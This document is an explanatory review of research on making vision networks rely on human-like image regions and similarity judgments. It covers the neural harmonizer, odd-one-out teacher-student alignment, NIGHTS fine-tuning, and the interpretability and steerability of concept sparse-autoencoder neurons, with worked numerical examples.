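People tend to recognise an animal by its face and a shovel by its blade, but a network may rely on the background, such as grass or a wall. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) examined whether more accurate networks use the same parts of a picture as people do.

The human data came mostly from ClickMe, an online game in which a player selects the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. The selected parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network, VGG16, tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The game produced maps of these parts for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Because their partner was a network, players may have partly learned what helps a network.

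Fel and colleagues made saliency maps for 84 networks and calculated the rank correlation between each network's map and the human map for each photograph. They averaged each network's correlations and divided by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two halves of the human players. A network with an average correlation of 0.33 would therefore be 50% aligned.

The most aligned network, DenseNet121, had an alignment of only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt, had 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 22% alignment. BagNet-33, which scores small patches separately, had the same alignment but only 63% accuracy. Averaging all the human maps gives a single map that mostly favours the centre of the picture, and half of the networks were no better aligned than this map.

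Fel and colleagues found the same pattern with 200 photographs from an earlier version of the game in which both players were people. In another experiment, 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal. Each picture revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that players had marked as important. The researchers measured how quickly accuracy rose as more of these pixels were visible, and again the more accurate networks tended to behave less like people.

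Fel and colleagues consider two explanations equally likely. The best networks may have become better than people at classifying ImageNet, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in the dataset, which would be a robustness problem.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for the perception of distorted images. It compares transformers with human judgments from the TID2013 dataset. Larger models, longer training, stronger regularisation and heavier alteration of the training images tended to improve classification but reduced agreement with the human judgments.

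### Training a network to look where people look

To test whether a network could be both accurate and human-like, Fel and colleagues added a term to the training objective. They call the method the neural harmonizer:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's saliency map and φ is the human map. Pᵢ produces copies of a map at several sizes, each blurrier than the last, so that the comparison covers both fine details and broad regions. The function z shifts and rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The last term penalises large weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the added terms.

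Suppose a map has only four regions: shoulder, head, reeds and water. The human values are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. After rescaling they are about 1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76, and removing the negative values leaves 1.68, 0, 0 and 0. If the network has 0.8 on the reeds and 0.2 on the head, the same steps turn its map into 0, 0, 1.68 and 0. The distance between the human and network maps is √(1.68² + 1.68²) ≈ 2.4. Moving the network's 0.8 from the reeds to the shoulder would reduce the distance to zero. Because of the rescaling, the network can't reduce the penalty by making its whole map fainter.

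Training with this term raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but hardly more accurate.

The higher alignment is partly expected, because training optimises a quantity close to the measure, although the researchers tested it on new photographs. The animal experiment is more convincing because the harmonised transformer also became more like people in how it used partly hidden pictures, which the extra term didn't directly require. The gain in accuracy is less certain. Fel and colleagues checked that their training schedule reproduced the published accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet50 without the new term, but they describe no such check for the transformer, so some of its 4% gain may come from the schedule.

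The harmonizer can make a network rely on more human-like image regions without reducing its accuracy. But it doesn't give any neuron a clear meaning, and Colin and colleagues found no clear link between relying on human-like regions and having features that people understand.

### Learning which picture is the odd one out

Similarity alignment also uses human judgments, but about whole pictures. A model can play the odd-one-out game by finding the two pictures it treats as most similar and rejecting the third. Human answers are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a fairly small set of them to train a model that could supply many more. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The method has three steps:

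1. The researchers take a large pretrained vision model and transform its activations, using one matrix and an offset, until it imitates people's choices and uncertainty on THINGS. This model becomes the teacher.
2. They sort ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's activations, and use the clusters to pick sets of three in which two pictures are usually more closely related. The teacher gives each picture a probability of being the odd one out.
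3. They fine-tune other pretrained models, the students, to produce the same probabilities.

Suppose the teacher gives a blackbird and a crow a similarity of 2, the blackbird and a red car 0.5, and the crow and the car 0. A standard way to turn these into probabilities is to take the exponential of each similarity and divide it by the sum of all three. The car is the odd one out if the two birds belong together, so the probability that it is the odd one out is e²/(e² + e^0.5 + e⁰) ≈ 74%. The probability is 16% for the crow and 10% for the blackbird.

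Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when they match. A student that initially rated all three pairs as equally similar would start with probabilities of one third each and a divergence of about 0.35. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than the answer "car" would, because they also show that the red shoulder patch makes the blackbird slightly more like the car than the crow is.

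The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of the THINGS test questions. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 66.7%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected a new set of human judgments, Levels, which tests broad and fine distinctions separately. On broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, an ordinary transformer chose the same picture as people 36.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best unaligned model, a DINOv2, reached 57.4%. After alignment, all the students scored between 65.7% and 68.6%, higher than the 61.9% agreement between individual people. This is possible because the models were scored against the majority's answer. The gains on fine distinctions were generally smaller.

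Before alignment, the transformer's activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background. After alignment, they were closer to those for other animals.

### What similarity alignment does for other tasks

The aligned students were also better at some ordinary vision tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained linear probes for four models on ten datasets, using just one labelled photograph per class. Alignment improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations, and DINOv2's accuracy at classifying pet breeds rose by a factor of 2.7.

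All the models improved on BREEDS, a set of tests in which the training and test photographs come from different subgroups of each class. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. The models also improved on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The researchers describe the gains as comparable to those of methods designed for robustness.

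These are substantial improvements, and it makes sense that a model which groups animals together should recognise an unfamiliar kind of dog. But prior knowledge matters more when a model learns from one example than when it learns from ImageNet's 1.2 million, so the results don't show that alignment raises ordinary accuracy when labels are plentiful. Comparing a student before and after fine-tuning also doesn't separate the value of the human judgments from what the student learned from a larger teacher.

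Results with another kind of similarity judgment were more mixed. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 sets of three synthetic images, each with a reference and two variations. The images in a set show roughly the same content but differ in things like pose, layout, colour and number of objects. People judged which variation looked more like the reference, and the dataset includes only sets on which all the raters agreed.

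Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the chosen image was closer to the reference than the rejected one by a margin of 0.05:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (d_rejected − d_chosen))

Each d is one minus the cosine similarity between an image's activations and the reference's. If the chosen image is at a distance of 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32, the model ranks them correctly, but the loss is still 0.03 because the gap is too small.

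The aligned models did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, probably because many of the training images differ in how many objects they contain. They also improved at finding a shop's photograph of a garment from a customer's photograph. For a combination of three models, the right garment came first in 23.4% of searches, up from 13.5%.

Alignment improved 16 of 20 results for labelling every part of a picture and 27 of 36 for estimating depth. Across both tasks, it improved 27 of 28 results for DINO but only 16 of 28 for its successor, DINOv2. Sundaram and colleagues point out that DINOv2's original training had already included some of the test datasets, so fine-tuning on other images may have made it less suited to them.

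Alignment made the models worse at classifying natural photographs. The researchers suggest that judgments about pose and layout may not help with classification, and that two pictures can look alike but belong to different categories. For example, a red-winged and a tricoloured blackbird might be in the same pose, and a model that learns to place them close together may have more trouble telling them apart.

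Both the type of judgment and the training method mattered. When Sundaram and colleagues used the same number of examples from THINGS instead of NIGHTS, the models got worse at counting and garment search. Muttenthaler and colleagues also used THINGS, but their models improved. They first adjusted a teacher model and then had it judge many ImageNet photographs, while Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned their models directly on the human answers.

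Earlier work also suggests that directly imposing human judgments on a model can make it worse at other tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes gLocal, a 2023 method by Muttenthaler and others that changes a model's broad groupings but preserves the relationships between similar images. Simpler transformations reduced performance on other tasks, while gLocal maintained or slightly improved it. This fits the blackbird example, because a model can learn that both species are birds and still distinguish them.

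### Comparing a model with its aligned version

These gains don't show that people understand the aligned models better, because a model can match human similarity judgments even if its neurons have no clear meanings. The comparisons of six models in Colin and colleagues' preprint also can't show whether alignment improves understanding, because those models also differed in their training data and objectives.

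*Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Colin and colleagues, compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of DINOv2 aligned to human similarity judgments. People found the aligned model's features significantly easier to interpret than those of either unaligned model. This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, because the aligned and unaligned DINOv2 share an architecture and original training. But they are only one pair, so the result may not hold for CLIP or a supervised transformer.

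The aligned features also tended to cover smaller areas of the picture and be less visually rich, which could be a drawback. A feature that responds to birds in general may be easy to recognise, but a birdwatcher who wants to know why the model labelled a bird a "tricoloured blackbird" needs a feature that responds to the white edge on the shoulder patch. The first feature would do better on a test of whether people can recognise features, even though the second would explain more about the decision.

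Colin and colleagues' other 2026 studies suggest that agreement with people about broad categories matters more than agreement about fine visual differences. Muttenthaler and colleagues' method improves broad agreement the most, so it looks promising for making features easier to understand. But the evidence against fine agreement is weaker than it seems. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, fine agreement was high for all the models and hardly varied between them. It therefore can't explain why some were easier to understand than others, but it could still be necessary for understanding any of them. A better test would align one copy of a model with broad judgments and another with fine judgments, then compare how well people understand each.

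### From understanding a feature to using it

People may want to change a model's output as well as understand it. They can correct a concept in a concept bottleneck model, as Koh and colleagues simulated, or steer a model by setting one of its features to a chosen value. Steering is predictable only if the feature's name matches both what activates it and how it affects the output.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 neurons, trained on CLIP's activations. It measures interpretability with CLIP-Dissect, which compares a neuron's activity across many images with CLIP's scores for a list of concepts. The best-matching concept becomes the neuron's name, and the strength of the match is the neuron's interpretability score.

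To measure steerability, they connected the autoencoder to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave LLaVA a blank white picture, set one autoencoder neuron to a fixed value and asked for a one-word description of the picture. The score was the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the neuron's name. For example, LLaVA answered "bread" when they turned on a neuron named "bread", and "cookie" when they turned on one named "chocolate syrup".

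Only 18.8% of the neurons scored high on both measures:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

"High" here means above the autoencoder's own average. Even an excellent autoencoder would have many neurons below its average, so the table doesn't show that 81% of the neurons are useless. The more informative finding is that interpretability barely predicts steerability. About 49% of the interpretable neurons were steerable, compared with 41% of the others. Both scores also depend on the name that CLIP-Dissect assigned, so a neuron with a strong effect but the wrong name would count as hard to steer.

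The autoencoder also lacked many concepts that a user might want. At least one neuron matched each of 96% of the concepts in Broden's list, but this fell to 73% for the list that VLG-CBM uses for ImageNet, even though the autoencoder was trained on ImageNet photographs.

Kulkarni and colleagues therefore deleted the neurons with the lowest combined scores, kept 30,000 and added new neurons for the missing concepts. They trained the new neurons to match CLIP's scores for those concepts and to help reconstruct the original activations. The average scores, with all other neurons set to zero during steering, were:

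| Neurons | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Original neurons they kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept neurons | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and new neurons together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Nearly all of the overall improvement comes from deleting low-scoring neurons, which raises the average without improving the remaining neurons. The new neurons do add missing concepts. They were easier to interpret than the kept neurons but harder to steer, so tying a neuron to a named concept didn't give it an equally strong effect on the output. Their interpretability score may also be inflated, because CLIP supplied the training targets and a larger version of CLIP was used in the evaluation.

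Research on sparse autoencoders for language models provides similar evidence. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that among the features best suited to steering, the correlation between interpretability and usefulness disappeared or became negative.

People can also consider only a limited number of concepts at once. In human studies, Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2023 that concept-based explanations became much less useful beyond about 32 concepts. This limit matters less for understanding a single decision if the model uses only a few concepts to make it. But a birdwatcher could not realistically check all 2,648 concepts in De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet bottleneck before deciding whether to trust it with new photographs.
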